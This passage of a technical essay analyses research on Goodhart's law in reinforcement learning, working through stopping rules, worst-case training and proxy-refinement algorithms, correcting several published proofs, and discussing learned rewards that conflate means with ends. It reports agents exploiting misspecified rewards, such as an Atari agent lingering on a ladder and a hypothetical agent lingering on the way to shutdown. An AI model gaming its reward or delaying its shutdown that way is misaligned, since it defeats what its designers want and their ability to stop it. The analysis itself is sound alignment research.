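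Even the direction of sparsity's effect is unclear. In the main study, σ is the fraction of reward values set to zero, which would mean that sparser rewards lead to smaller drops. But the follow-up's standard setting is σ = 1, which would set every reward to zero under that definition. If σ in the follow-up is instead the fraction of values kept, sparser rewards lead to larger drops.

The number of states showed no effect, either between 8 and 64 states or in a second set of larger processes. Karwowski and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem will persist in more realistic environments. That inference is reasonable for random processes, where extra states add no new structure, but the result provides little evidence about environments that become more complicated as they grow.

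### What stopping cost

With the stopping rule in place, the drop height was zero in every case. The theorem predicts this, since the rule's threshold in these experiments appears to come from the actual angle between the proxy and the true reward, which a designer would not know. The test confirms that the program works and that 27 levels of pressure are close enough together. (Numerical instability left 320 of the 30,400 results without a value.)

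The cost is the more informative result. The table gives the percentage of true reward lost under maximum-entropy training:

| Environment | Mean loss | Median loss | Loss exceeded in a quarter of runs | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff worlds | 44.5 | 44.4 | 71.8 | 14.4 |
| Gridworlds with a free route | 41.2 | 36.1 | 70.0 | 62.4 |
| Other gridworlds | 28.8 | 21.1 | 46.5 | 20.6 |
| Trees | 20.1 | 9.6 | 35.6 | 48.5 |
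| Random processes | 10.4 | 0.1 | 14.9 | 43.0 |

Boltzmann rationality gives means within about two percentage points of these. The average loss across all environments is 26 percent. In random processes, half the runs lose almost nothing and a minority lose a lot.

Karwowski and colleagues don't define the percentage. They must be comparing the stopping point with the end of training, because some of the results are gains and no point on a path can beat its peak. The largest loss in nearly every row of their results is 100 percent, which suggests that 100 percent means the rule never left the starting policy. On that scale, the rule loses 50 percent with proxy C in the square. It stops at the bottom wall with a true return of 1.0, compared with 0.5 for the random policy and the 1.5 that full training would have reached. With proxy A it gains 33 percent, because it stops at 1.17 and full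 training ends at 1.0.

Stopping could still be worthwhile in the runs where the true return does fall. For those runs, Karwowski and colleagues fitted a straight line:

share of reward lost = 0.388 − 1.863 × drop height

The line crosses zero at a drop height of 0.21. So even among runs with a real fall, the stopping rule on average gains more true return than it loses only when full training would have lost more than a fifth of the range of true return, and most drops are much smaller. The line is a rough guide, since it accounts for only 23 percent of the variation.

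The losses occur because optimisation stops to protect a single candidate reward when most of the others would still rise. They are smaller at smaller angles, because the path can take more turns before it stops.

The paper does not explain why stopping early lost the most reward in cliff worlds. One possible reason is that a few large penalties account for most of the length of the projected reward. Suppose there are ten equally likely starting states with two actions each, and the better action is worth 5 more than the other in one state and 1 more in the remaining nine. The choice worth 5 accounts for 25/34, or 74 percent, of the squared length. For any bound above 31 degrees, the rule stops training as soon as the agent always gets that choice right. At that point the agent takes the better action only 60 percent of the time in each of the other nine states, and has achieved about half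 the possible gain in proxy return. In a cliff world, the rule may similarly stop training after the agent has learned to avoid the cliff but before it has learned the route to the goal.

Karwowski and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their figures. In their forum post, they recommend the rule when preventing Goodharting matters much more than good performance.

### A bound on the loss

Proposition 5 in the paper is meant to limit how much true return the agent can miss. It compares the policy πₙ that steepest ascent has reached with π*, the best policy for the true reward, which need not be where training on the proxy would end. If both rewards have length 1 and are θ apart, then

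J0(π*) − J0(πₙ) ≤ diameter(Ω) − ‖ηₙ − η₀‖ cos θ

The diameter is the largest distance between two points of the polytope. The argument is that the reward has length 1, so the true return can't vary by more than the diameter, and that the agent has already gained at least the distance travelled times cos θ.

The inequality holds at the end of the first straight segment. The path has moved parallel to the projected proxy, and the true return has risen by the segment's length times cos θ times the length of the projected true reward. The projected true reward can have length less than 1, but the total range then shrinks in proportion, so the inequality still holds.

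After a turn, the line from the starting point to the current policy is no longer parallel to the proxy, and the bound can fail. In one example, the agent chooses once per episode among three actions in a single state, so Ω is a triangle with sides of length √2. The true rewards are (−0.707, 0.707, 0) and the proxy rewards are (−0.789, 0.211, 0.577), with an angle of 45 degrees between them. The agent starts by always taking the first action.

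| Point on the path | Action probabilities | True return | Actual loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0, 0) | −0.707 | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| Wall | (0, 0.268, 0.732) | 0.189 | 0.518 | 0.518 |
| End | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.707 | 0.414 |

The bound is exact until the path reaches the wall. The path then turns towards the third action, and the true return falls while the distance from the start keeps growing. The extra distance still counts as progress in the formula. The final loss is 0.707, well above the proposition's limit of 0.414.

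Replacing cos θ with cos(θ + β) corrects the bound, where β is the angle between the proxy and the straight line from the first policy to the last. This is because the angle between the true reward and that line is at most θ + β. In the triangle, β is 15 degrees and the corrected bound at the end is 1.414 − 1.414 × 0.5 = 0.707, which equals the actual loss.

The stopping rule would halt this path at the wall, where the original bound still holds. But when θ is small, the rule can let a path continue through turns, and the published proof does not cover those cases. The error here would not show if the path started from the uniformly random policy, because that path is shorter and the bound at its end is looser, at 0.84.

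Even where it is valid, the bound is often too loose to be useful. For proxy C in the square, it allows a loss of 1.74 at the bottom wall, when the entire range of true return is 2 and the actual loss is 0.5. The diameter is hard to compute in large processes, so Karwowski and colleagues suggest using 2/(1 − γ) instead. No two occupancy measures are more than √2/(1 − γ) apart, so with this value the bound never drops below 0.59/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, it would allow a loss of 5.9 even after training on a perfect proxy.

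### Would the rule stop Mario before the first pit?

The commenter who answered the *Super Mario* objection by pointing to the bound on the angle also replied that the objection seems to be about small changes in action probabilities, whereas the paper's angles concern small changes in occupancy measures.

A small example level shows why this difference matters. The agent either stands still, which ends the episode, or steps right to the edge of a pit. At the edge, it either steps into the pit or jumps across. Each step to the right earns 1, including the one into the pit, and a jump leads to the rest of the level, which is worth 10. Rewards are not discounted. The agent initially takes each action with probability 1/2, so it falls in a quarter of the time.

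The objection correctly describes gradient ascent on the two action probabilities, which at first raises the probability of stepping right faster than the probability of jumping, so the agent falls in more often. Steepest ascent through occupancy measures instead raises the frequency of jumps more than twice as fast as the frequency of steps to the edge, so falls become rarer from the start. The projected angle between the proxy and a reward for falling in is 123 degrees, so that reward lies outside any cone for which the theorem holds.

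The rule doesn't stop this agent early either. The path has one turn, where the slope drops to 84 percent of its maximum, so any bound up to 57 degrees lets training continue until the agent always steps right and jumps. Even the first step of gradient ascent on the action probabilities would pass the test for bounds up to 50 degrees. The pit reward would rise and later fall under that kind of training, but its fall doesn't matter because it isn't a candidate.

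The result depends on how much reward lies beyond the pit. If a jump earned only 1, like an ordinary step, the proxy would score jumping and falling the same. The pit reward would then be 66 degrees from the proxy, and a designer who could not rule out an angle that large would have to count the pit reward as a candidate for the true reward.

A full level has many obstacles, and each one adds turns at which the slope falls, so a single pit is a favourable case. The measured losses suggest that the objection is too strong for random processes, where the median loss is 0.1 percent. It is stronger for the gridworlds, which are closer to a video game. There the rule lost between 29 and 41 percent of the true reward on average, even though it had the correct angle.

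## Two alternatives to stopping: training for the worst case and refining the proxy

The stopping rule only determines where to stop along the path taken by optimising the proxy, and it uses the same bound on the angle throughout. Karwowski and colleagues propose two ways to relax these limits. One is to search the whole polytope for the policy with the best worst case, whether or not it lies on the path. The other is to obtain a better proxy whenever the stopping test fails, and then continue optimising. They give a proof for each proposal but report experiments only on the stopping rule.

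### The best policy for the least favourable reward

Any policy can be described by its displacement, x = η − η_ref, from a reference policy such as the one already in use. The distance moved along the projected proxy is a = x · u1, and the distance moved across it, b, is the length of what remains of x after removing the part along u1.

Now take a candidate reward at angle φ from the proxy, with the same projected length. The most damage it can do is to point directly against the sideways movement, and the change in its return is then

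‖MR1‖ × (a cos φ − b sin φ)

If a is positive, this shrinks as φ grows, so the least favourable candidate lies on the edge of the reward cone, at φ = θ. If a is negative, the proxy itself already counts the move as a loss, and the reference policy is the better choice. Dividing by ‖MR1‖ cos θ, which is positive for any θ below 90 degrees, leaves the objective

maximise a − b tan θ

Each unit of sideways movement must therefore come with at least tan θ units of movement along the proxy. This minimum is 0.18 for a cone of 10 degrees, 0.75 for 36.9 degrees and 1.73 for 60 degrees. The condition is the same as Proposition 4 in the paper, except for the choice of reference.

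The objective is concave, which means that its value at any point between two policies is at least the corresponding weighted average of their values. This holds because the worst-case gain is the minimum of many linear functions, and such a minimum is always concave. (Karwowski and colleagues write "convex", but their argument needs concavity.) Concavity makes every local optimum a global optimum. If some policy had a higher value than a local optimum, so would every point on the straight line between them, including points arbitrarily close to the local optimum, which contradicts its being a local optimum.

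In a small process we can find the best policy with standard software, by solving

maximise a − s tan θ, subject to

Aη = μ and η ≥ 0

a = (η − η_ref) · u1

‖η − η_ref − a u1‖ ≤ s

Every line of this program is linear except the last, which limits the length of a vector, so it is a second-order cone program. It has one variable for each state-action pair, plus a and s. Solving it doesn't require tracing a path or listing the corners.

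On the square with proxy A, θ = 36.9 degrees and the random policy as reference, training for the worst case selects the same point where the stopping rule halts, p = 1 and q = 2/3. The straight line from the centre to that point runs along the proxy direction. Going further up the wall gains 1 unit along the proxy for every 3 units across it, and at a rate of 0.75 the penalty for those 3 units is 2.25, which exceeds the gain. The two methods agree on the square for every bound below 90 degrees. For bounds up to 18.4 degrees, both continue to the corner.

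Worst-case training and the stopping rule can disagree in higher dimensions. In the cube with proxy advantages 6, 3 and 2, the final corner remains the best worst-case policy for bounds up to 20.7 degrees, but the stopping rule halts early for any bound above 16.6 degrees. Past 20.7 degrees, the worst-case policy moves away from the corner gradually instead of jumping from turn to turn.

### Why the reference policy matters

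Worst-case training needs a common baseline for comparing candidate rewards, and the reference policy provides one because its gain is zero under every candidate. The reference policy is itself always an option, so the chosen policy can't have a lower true return than the reference as long as the bound on the angle holds.

The choice of reference affects the answer. The table shows the results for proxy A with θ = 36.9 degrees:

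| Measured from | Best p | Best q | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy, p = q = 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1.17 |
| Always the second action, p = q = 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1.33 |
| The proxy's own optimum, p = q = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The origin | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The third row is correct. Every move away from the proxy's optimum lowers the proxy return, and the proxy is one of the candidate rewards, so no move does better in the worst case than staying at that optimum.

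The last row is the version in Karwowski and colleagues' paper. It splits η itself into a part along the projected proxy and a sideways part perpendicular to it, so it measures from the origin. The origin is not a policy, and it lies off the flat space that contains the polytope, at a distance of 0.5 in the square. Every policy's sideways part includes this offset, so its length is √(0.25 + b²), where b is the real sideways movement. For small b this length hardly grows, so most of the penalty disappears and the formula selects the corner that plain optimisation of the proxy would have reached.

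The proof goes wrong at the same place. It finds the least favourable candidate by rotating the proxy's vector in the plane that contains η and MR1. If η has a component perpendicular to the polytope, the rotated vector does too, so it isn't a projected reward. Replacing η with a displacement between two policies fixes the proof.

One could also project η before splitting it, which makes the reference the point of the flat space nearest the origin. That point is the random policy in the square, but in processes where one state leads to another, it may have negative entries and correspond to no policy. The guarantee of doing at least as well as the reference is then meaningless.

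The paper's shorter form of the objective contains another slip. It multiplies the sideways part by tan θ × ‖MR1‖ but omits ‖MR1‖ from the other term. Doubling every proxy reward would then double the penalty, even though the doubling doesn't change how the proxy ranks policies.

### The same idea in robust reinforcement learning

Robust reinforcement learning also trains for the least favourable case, usually with uncertain transitions. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, study known transitions and an uncertain reward. They start from a nominal reward, which plays the part of the proxy, and allow every reward within distance α of it. When distance is ordinary length, the worst reward for a policy is

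R1 − α η / ‖η‖

so an adversary takes most from the state-action pairs that the agent visits most. The policy's worst-case return is

η · R1 − α ‖η‖

Uncertainty about the reward has become a penalty on the occupancy measure. The penalty is smaller for a policy that spreads its visits evenly, much as an entropy bonus favours random behaviour. This preference depends on how we measure distance. If α limits the error in each entry separately, the penalty is α times the sum of the entries of η, which is α/(1 − γ) for every policy, so the worst case ranks policies exactly as the nominal reward does.

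Measuring from the origin is valid here because a ball around R1 fixes the level of every reward in it. But the ball also contains weakened copies of the proxy and rewards that differ from it only in level, which leave all preferences unchanged. Its penalty therefore applies to movement in every direction, including along the proxy, while the cone's penalty applies only to sideways movement. In the square, the smallest ball around proxy A that contains the true reward has radius 2. The robust policy for that ball has p = 1 and q = 0.83, with a true return of 1.09. The cone, measured from the random policy, gives a true return of 1.17.

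For convex sets of rewards, Gadot and colleagues prove that it makes no difference whether the designer chooses the policy first or the adversary chooses the reward first. The cone with fixed length isn't convex, but adding averages of its members leaves the worst case unchanged, so the result still applies. It explains the random choice in state Y. The first action in Y is good under some candidates in the cone around proxy A and bad under others, and a suitable average of them makes the two actions equally good. Under that average every value of q is equally good, and q = 2/3 is the value that protects the designer against the candidates on both sides.

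Gadot and colleagues also show why the usual algorithm for robust problems fails with a cone. The algorithm works state by state and lets the adversary choose the worst reward in each state independently. When all states share a single limit on error, this lets the adversary use the full limit in every state at once, so the resulting policy is too cautious. They instead adjust the policy along the gradient of the worst-case return, and they prove that the gap to the best robust policy shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k steps, for most ways of measuring distance.

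In one experiment, they drew 1,000 test rewards at random around the nominal reward, with errors correlated across states, and averaged the worst 5 percent of returns. The policy trained with a shared budget did better than the one trained with a separate budget for each state, and was less sensitive to a wrong α. They also trained agents on two simulated control tasks, using a learned estimate of the occupancy measure, and then moved a penalised region that the agents had encountered in training. When the region moved far, their agents outperformed both a standard algorithm and one trained on varied rewards. These results support penalties on occupancy measures in general, but don't test the cone.

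### Asking for a better proxy when the test fails

The second proposal uses the stopping test to decide when to spend money. Designers often have a cheap proxy and an expensive source of better information, such as expert judgement. Karwowski and colleagues suppose that each query to the source returns a new proxy and a valid bound on its angle to the true reward, and that these bounds shrink towards zero. With the corrections explained below, the procedure is:

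1. Find the permitted direction in which the current proxy return rises fastest.
2. If the slope is below sin θ × ‖MR1‖, query the source, replace the proxy and the bound, and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, move in that direction until a wall blocks the way, and return to step 1.
4. Finish when no permitted direction raises the proxy return.

On the square, training on proxy A reaches the right-hand wall and the test fails. Suppose a query then returns a proxy that gives 4 for the first action in X and −1 for the first action in Y, with a bound of 8 degrees. The bound is valid because the real angle is 4.4 degrees. The steepest permitted direction now points down the wall, with a slope of 24 percent of the maximum. This exceeds the 14 percent threshold, so the path moves down to p = 1 and q = 0. After this single query, the true return rises from 1.17 to its highest value, 1.5.

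The loop as printed would not do this. It queries the source while η · t ≤ θ, where t is the direction of travel. This condition compares a dot product with an angle and omits the reward, whereas Theorem 1 requires comparing R1 · t with sin θ × ‖MR1‖. At the random policy in the square, all entries of η are equal and the entries of t add up to zero, so η · t is zero in every direction. Since θ is always positive, the program would query the source forever without taking a step.

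Besides correcting the inequality, the program has to compute a new direction after each query, because the printed loop replaces the proxy but keeps the old direction. At the wall under proxy A, the old direction points upwards, and the true return falls along it. As the proxies improve, their returns fall along it too, so no query can make the step pass.

### Does it end at the true optimum?

Karwowski and colleagues claim in Proposition 6 that the algorithm always ends at the best policy for the true reward. By Theorem 1, no step lowers the true return, and they add that the algorithm can stop only at the true optimum. They then argue that the number of queries is finite. Steepest ascent always moves along the projection of the proxy onto one of finitely many faces. Once the proxy is close enough to the true reward, the projections of the two rewards are less than 90 degrees apart on every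 face, so no further step can lower the true return.

The algorithm stops when no permitted direction raises the *proxy* return, and the bound may still be wide at that point, so the claim about where it stops is false. If the states are those of the square but X occurs in four episodes out of five, the projected angle between proxy A and the true reward is still 36.9 degrees, but the polytope is a long rectangle. Steepest ascent from the random policy reaches the top wall first, at p = 0.875 and q = 1. It then moves right along that wall, where the slope is 95 percent of the maximum, far above the threshold of 60 percent, and ends at p = q = 1 without a query. The true return rises from 1.1 to 1.9 at the wall and then to 2.2 at the end, but the best policy has q = 0 and a return of 2.4.

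The test checks whether the return under any candidate reward would fall along the next step, but not whether a different policy would have a higher return under some candidate. A second test before the algorithm finishes can repair this. If every permitted direction lowers the proxy return by at least sin θ × ‖MR1‖ per unit of distance, no direction can raise the return under any candidate, so the policy is optimal for all of them. Otherwise, the algorithm queries again. In the rectangle, reducing q lowers the proxy return at only 32 percent of the maximum rate, below the 60 percent threshold, so the repaired algorithm requests a better proxy and continues.

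The other half of the proof also needs the extra condition that the true reward has no ties. Suppose that in the original square the true reward is 3 for the first action in X and 0 for both actions in Y. Any proxy that is slightly wrong will favour one action in Y. After p reaches 1, the slope along the wall is sin φ × ‖MR1‖, where φ is the real angle between the two rewards. A valid bound is larger than φ, so the test fails after every query, however good the proxy becomes. The policy is already optimal, but the program can't verify this, so it never finishes. Designers could instead accept a policy within a small margin of the best.

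The guarantee depends heavily on the assumptions about the source, and one invalid bound is enough to undo it. With the mistaken bound of 18 degrees on proxy A, the algorithm accepts the wrong corner of the original square as optimal, even with the added test. The bounds also have to keep shrinking. If experts can't narrow the angle below, say, 10 degrees, the algorithm can get stuck where only a narrower bound would let it move, and it then amounts to the stopping rule with a better proxy. Karwowski and colleagues offer the algorithm as a theoretical basis for practical training and don't estimate how many queries a real task would take.

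### How much information a proxy needs

A source whose bounds shrink to zero can supply any amount of information about the true reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much is needed if designers must fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. In the paper's model, the true reward assigns a value to each possible outcome, and the proxy can depend on it only through a message of limited length. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

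They compare the agent with two benchmarks. V₀ is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. V̄ is the average true reward a fully capable agent achieves when it optimises a reward that contains no such information, and σ̄ is the standard deviation. They assume that V̄ is well below V₀. They reason that a robot with random controls falls over and lies there, whereas a highly capable robot with a random goal may rearrange the world to reach it. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two benchmarks.

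To stay above the threshold, the message must contain at least

D / p

bits. Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome, averaged over environments. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between a coin that lands heads with probability V† and one that lands heads with probability V̄ + σ̄/2. If these are 0.5 and 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If each outcome is attainable with a probability of one in a million, the message needs at least 2.3 million bits.

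The division by p matters most because a single good outcome may take few bits to name but will probably turn out to be unattainable. The designers don't know which outcomes the environment will allow, so the proxy has to rank a good outcome highest in nearly every case that might arise. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan and suggest that a coding agent might need one covering millions or billions of outcomes, with terabytes for each. That estimate looks too high, because the bound counts only the bits needed to single out some acceptable outcome, not the terabytes it may take to describe one in full. Few bits are needed unless acceptable outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

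The strongest assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing one reveals nothing about the others. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes that share the same reward, but the groups must still be independent. A finite Markov decision process is at the other extreme, because one reward vector determines the returns of all policies. In a 100-dimensional polytope, it would take a message of at least about 255 bits to place a typical true reward within 10 degrees of the proxy. The bound of Marklund and colleagues doesn't apply to the square, because a proxy chosen at random leads to each of the square's corners equally often. On average, such a proxy does as well as the random policy, so there can be no threshold between the two benchmarks.

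Their last theorem concerns agents that optimise less. Let P₀ be the uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies. Instead of the proxy's optimum, the agent picks a policy π with a probability proportional to

P₀(π) e^(λ × proxy return of π)

where λ can be any positive number. However few bits the designers can send, some proxy within that limit and some λ give an expected true reward above V₀. The only condition, apart from finite sets of policies and outcomes, is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true reward.

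This works because, for small λ, the true return changes in proportion to the covariance between proxy return and true return across the starting policies, so a slight positive covariance is enough to raise it. Similarly, an angle below 90 degrees is enough for the true return to rise along the first segment of steepest ascent. On the square with proxy A, if P₀ gives the four deterministic policies equal weight, the formula reproduces the earlier maximum-entropy path, along which the true return rises and then falls. The theorem guarantees that a gain exists, but designers can't use it to determine how large the gain is or which λ achieves it.

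Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the agent keep learning about people's preferences while it acts. Their lower bound covers only proxies fixed in advance, so it doesn't rule this out. The algorithm of Karwowski and colleagues queries the source when the test fails. The environment is known by then, so the source no longer has to supply information about environments that never arise. Marklund and colleagues leave for future work whether this reduces the information needed to an amount people can supply.

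## A proxy 2.5 degrees from the truth that selects the worst policy

The stopping rule, worst-case training and the refinement algorithm all use the projected angle to measure how good a proxy is. In the simulations, proxies at small angles did little harm on average. But a small angle doesn't guarantee little harm in a particular process, because the harm also depends on the polytope's shape, and some polytopes are very long and thin.

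Consider an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 that makes a single choice among three actions. Action A ends the episode with a reward of 0, and action C ends it with a reward of 1. Action B pays nothing at first but moves the agent to a permanent state, where the true reward is −1/99 per step forever. The proxy differs from the true reward only in the permanent state, where it pays 2/99 per step. The discounted visits to that state add up to 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 99, which gives these returns:

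| Action | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

Always taking B is the best policy for the proxy but the worst for the true reward. The projected angle between the two rewards is about 2.5 degrees.

### A long, thin triangle

The occupancy measure has four entries, one for each action and one for the permanent state. The three deterministic policies A, B and C are the points (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 99) and (0, 0, 1, 0), so the polytope is a triangle. A and C are 1.41 apart, but B is 99.01 from each of them because the agent spends so long in the permanent state under B.

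We can draw the triangle with A at (−0.71, 0), C at (0.71, 0) and B at (0, 99). The projected true reward is then the arrow (0.707, −0.015) and the projected proxy is (0.707, 0.015). The arrows lie 1.23 degrees from the horizontal on opposite sides, so the angle between them is about 2.5 degrees. Because B is 99 units above the line AC, the small vertical components lower its true reward by 99 × 0.015, or about 1.5, and raise its proxy reward by the same amount, a difference of 3. The horizontal components, which are the same for both rewards, make a difference of only 1 between A and C.

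How far the proxy's arrow can turn from the true reward before its best policy changes depends on the direction. The best policy switches from C to B after 1.64 degrees anticlockwise, but remains C for 88.8 degrees clockwise.

No smaller nonzero angle is safe in every process either. With a discount factor of 0.999, the discounted visits to the permanent state add up to 999. Setting the rewards there to −1/999 and 2/999 leaves every return in the table unchanged but shrinks the angle to 0.24 degrees. We can make the angle as small as we like by moving the discount factor closer to 1, and the proxy will still select the worst policy.

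The angle also depends on how we list the states, as it did with the coloured walls in the square. If we give ended episodes their own state, in which the agent collects zero reward forever, the polytope becomes even longer and the angle in the original process drops from 2.5 to 1.7 degrees.

### What the angle can guarantee

There is a bound on the harm, and it shows what the angle leaves out. Let u0 and u1 be the projected true reward and the projected proxy, both scaled to length 1. Let d be the step from the proxy's best policy to the true best policy. The regret of the proxy's best policy is

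d · u0 = d · (u0 − u1) + d · u1

The last term is zero or negative, because no policy has a higher proxy return than the proxy's own optimum. The other term is at most the length of d times the length of u0 − u1. The length of d can't exceed the diameter of the polytope, and two arrows of length 1 at an angle θ are 2 sin(θ/2) apart. Therefore

regret ≤ 2 sin(θ/2) × diameter(Ω)

For a true reward of any other length, the right side gains a factor of ‖MR0‖. In the triangle this gives 0.043 × 99 × 0.707 = 3.0. The actual regret is 2, which is also the whole range of true return, so the designers learn nothing from the bound. The bound exceeds the regret by 1 because the proof discards a term that equals 1 here, the amount by which B scores higher than C on the proxy.

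Dividing by the range of true return makes the problem clearer:

regret / range ≤ 2 sin(θ/2) × diameter / width

The width is the extent of the polytope along the true reward's arrow. A reward of length 1 that pointed up the triangle would vary by 99, but the true reward, at the same length, varies by only 2.8 because it points almost straight across. A slight error along the triangle can therefore change the proxy by more than the true reward's whole range. The ratio of diameter to width is 35, and the bound falls below 100 percent of the range only when θ is less than 1.64 degrees. The proxy's choice can switch to B at that same angle, so no bound based on the angle can be tighter for this true reward.

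On the square from earlier, a much larger angle leads to far less regret. Proxy A is 36.9 degrees from the true reward, but the bound limits the regret to 71 percent of the range, and the actual regret is 25 percent.

The theorem on STARC metrics bounds the harm by a constant U times the distance between two rewards, and the same argument gives a value for U. Since the designers don't know the true reward's direction, they have to divide the diameter by the smallest width in any direction, which gives 1.4 for the square and 70 for the triangle.

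Karwowski and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the norm of the transition matrix, which shapes the polytope, might limit the damage when designers underestimate the angle, but they leave this to future work. The polytope's diameter does limit the damage, but in a long polytope this limit is too loose to help. Their Proposition 5 gives an even looser limit, allowing a loss of more than 98 at the first wall of the triangle, although the true return can vary by only 2.

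### Where the stopping rule stops

The stopping rule prevents this loss if it is given the right angle. Steepest ascent from the uniformly random policy moves almost horizontally until it reaches the boundary where A's probability is zero. By then, C's probability has risen from 1/3 to almost 2/3, and the true return has risen from 0 to 0.33. The only way to raise the proxy return further is to replace C with B. The slope in that direction is 1.4 percent of its maximum, which is below the 4.3 percent threshold for a bound of 2.5 degrees, so the rule stops the ascent there. Without the rule, the true return would fall from 0.33 to −1. With returns rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that is a drop height of 0.67.

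A slope of 1.4 percent corresponds to an angle of 0.8 degrees. If the designers believe that the proxy is within 0.8 degrees of the true reward, the rule lets training continue to the worst policy. An error of less than two degrees in their estimate is enough to remove all the protection, and nobody has proposed a way to estimate the angle that accurately for a realistic task.

Even with a correct bound, the rule achieves only a third of the available return of 1, which always taking C would give, because the path hardly moves lengthwise before it reaches the wall. The rule leaves B's probability close to its initial value, whatever that is. Here it goes from 0.3333 to 0.3334. If training starts from the policy that always takes A, the same rule with the same bound ends at a true return of 0.999. Worst-case training stops at the same two points if it uses each starting policy as its reference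 policy. For designers with a thin polytope, a starting policy that avoids long commitments can help more than a better stopping test.

The true return doesn't rise initially under maximum-entropy training or Boltzmann rationality. Both make the probabilities of A, B and C proportional to 1, e^(2/α) and e^(1/α). B is more likely than C at every finite α, so the true return is negative from the first step. The first step of this path replaces A with B and has 2.9 percent of the maximum slope. With a bound of 2.5 degrees, the rule stops before this step and returns the random policy, which has a true return of 0.

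### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

The triangle matters in practice because a common kind of mistake can lead designers to make errors in its dangerous direction. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe this mistake in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. They distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want because of what they lead to. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that wrongly assumes the person enjoys vegetables will keep serving them when it could have looked for healthier ice cream.

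The example has three states: a common state with reward 0, an instrumental goal with reward −1, and a terminal goal with a large reward M. In the first two states the agent can stay or try to move on. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε. An attempt to leave the instrumental goal always succeeds and takes the agent to the terminal goal, from which it returns to the common state. The objective is the undiscounted average reward per step over an infinite run.

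The best policy always tries to move, and its average reward is

ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.97. The worst policy moves to the instrumental goal and stays there, for an average of −1.

The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value, meaning that an agent in that state can expect a lot of reward soon. Write V* for the value of each state under the best policy. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy conflates reward and value, to degree β, if it ranks policies in the same way as the blend

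(1 − β) × true reward + β × V*

for some β above 0 and at most 1. Their main theorem concerns proxies whose degree of conflation is at least some fixed β*, however small. If M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is optimal for such a proxy has a true average reward of −1. The proof takes ε below β*/3 and M above 9/β*², so for 5 percent conflation it needs M to exceed 3,600.

Much less is enough in practice. The proxy prefers staying at the instrumental goal to moving on whenever

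proxy(instrumental) > [proxy(common) + ε × proxy(terminal)] / (1 + ε)

The terminal goal's reward is multiplied by the small factor ε, because each visit commits the agent to a long wait in the common state. The instrumental goal is one step from the terminal goal, so its value is nearly as high. A blend with weight β therefore raises its proxy reward by about βM, and staying there earns more proxy reward once β exceeds roughly ε + 1/M. For M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the exact threshold is 2.0 percent.

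The geometry resembles that of the first example. Each policy determines the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. The achievable shares form a triangle, which is flat because no policy lets the agent spend much time at the terminal goal. The true reward points almost straight across the flat side. With M = 100, ε = 0.01 and 5 percent conflation, the angle between the true reward and the proxy, measured in the plane of this triangle, is again 2.5 degrees. As the reward turns from the true one towards the proxy, the optimal policy switches to the worst one after 1.0 degree.

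Marklund and colleagues don't consider the stopping rule, but it does much better in this triangle. If steepest ascent starts from a policy that stays or moves with equal probability, it passes through the best policy's corner before it turns towards the instrumental goal. Any bound between 1.5 and 32 degrees stops it at that corner. The rule therefore gets all of the available return in this triangle and a third of it in the other, even though both triangles are long and narrow and both proxies are at the same angle to the true reward.

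Designers sometimes put value into a proxy deliberately, by adding rewards for progress to speed up learning, but Marklund and colleagues concentrate on rewards learned from people's choices. They assume that a person comparing two short stretches of behaviour considers both the rewards along the way and the value of the state where each stretch ends, whereas the standard learning method assumes that only rewards count. If the data consist of single steps from a shared starting state, the starting reward is the same on both sides, so the person's choices depend only on the values of the two next states. With unlimited data that link all the states, the learned reward equals V* plus a constant, which is complete conflation. The optimal policy for it then has an average of −1 for every ε between 0 and 1, as long as M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is only 1.12 at ε = 0.1.

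A bonus for progress can be harmless if it equals the *change* in value from one state to the next. An agent that stays put then gets no bonus, and over a long run the bonuses cancel, as in potential-based shaping. Marklund and colleagues cite a closely related result by Knox and colleagues (2024), who used the advantage of each action over the best available one as the reward. The optimal policies stayed the same, but agents did poorly in experiments where the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

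The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same failure wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some state with high value and low reward is easy to occupy, but they leave a general theorem to future work. They also concede that real learned rewards probably don't match their exact definition of conflation. Their best outside evidence is a 2018 study in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. It stayed at the top rung because the learned reward was high for being close to success. This fits the account well, though one video game can't show how common the problem is. Their other applications, an AI therapist that never finishes a treatment and an agent that lingers on the way to being shut down, are hypothetical.

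### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, commenting on the forum post by Karwowski and colleagues, objected that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. Suppose, he argued, that a proxy utility is always within ε of the true utility. At worst, the proxy is ε too low for the truly best option and ε too high for the option it selects, so the selected option's true utility is within 2ε of the best. He concluded that a proxy that is approximately right everywhere is safe to optimise, and that real failures must come from proxies that are not approximately right somewhere. One of his examples is the Soviet nail factories, which were supposed to make useful nails but were rewarded for the number produced, and made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones.

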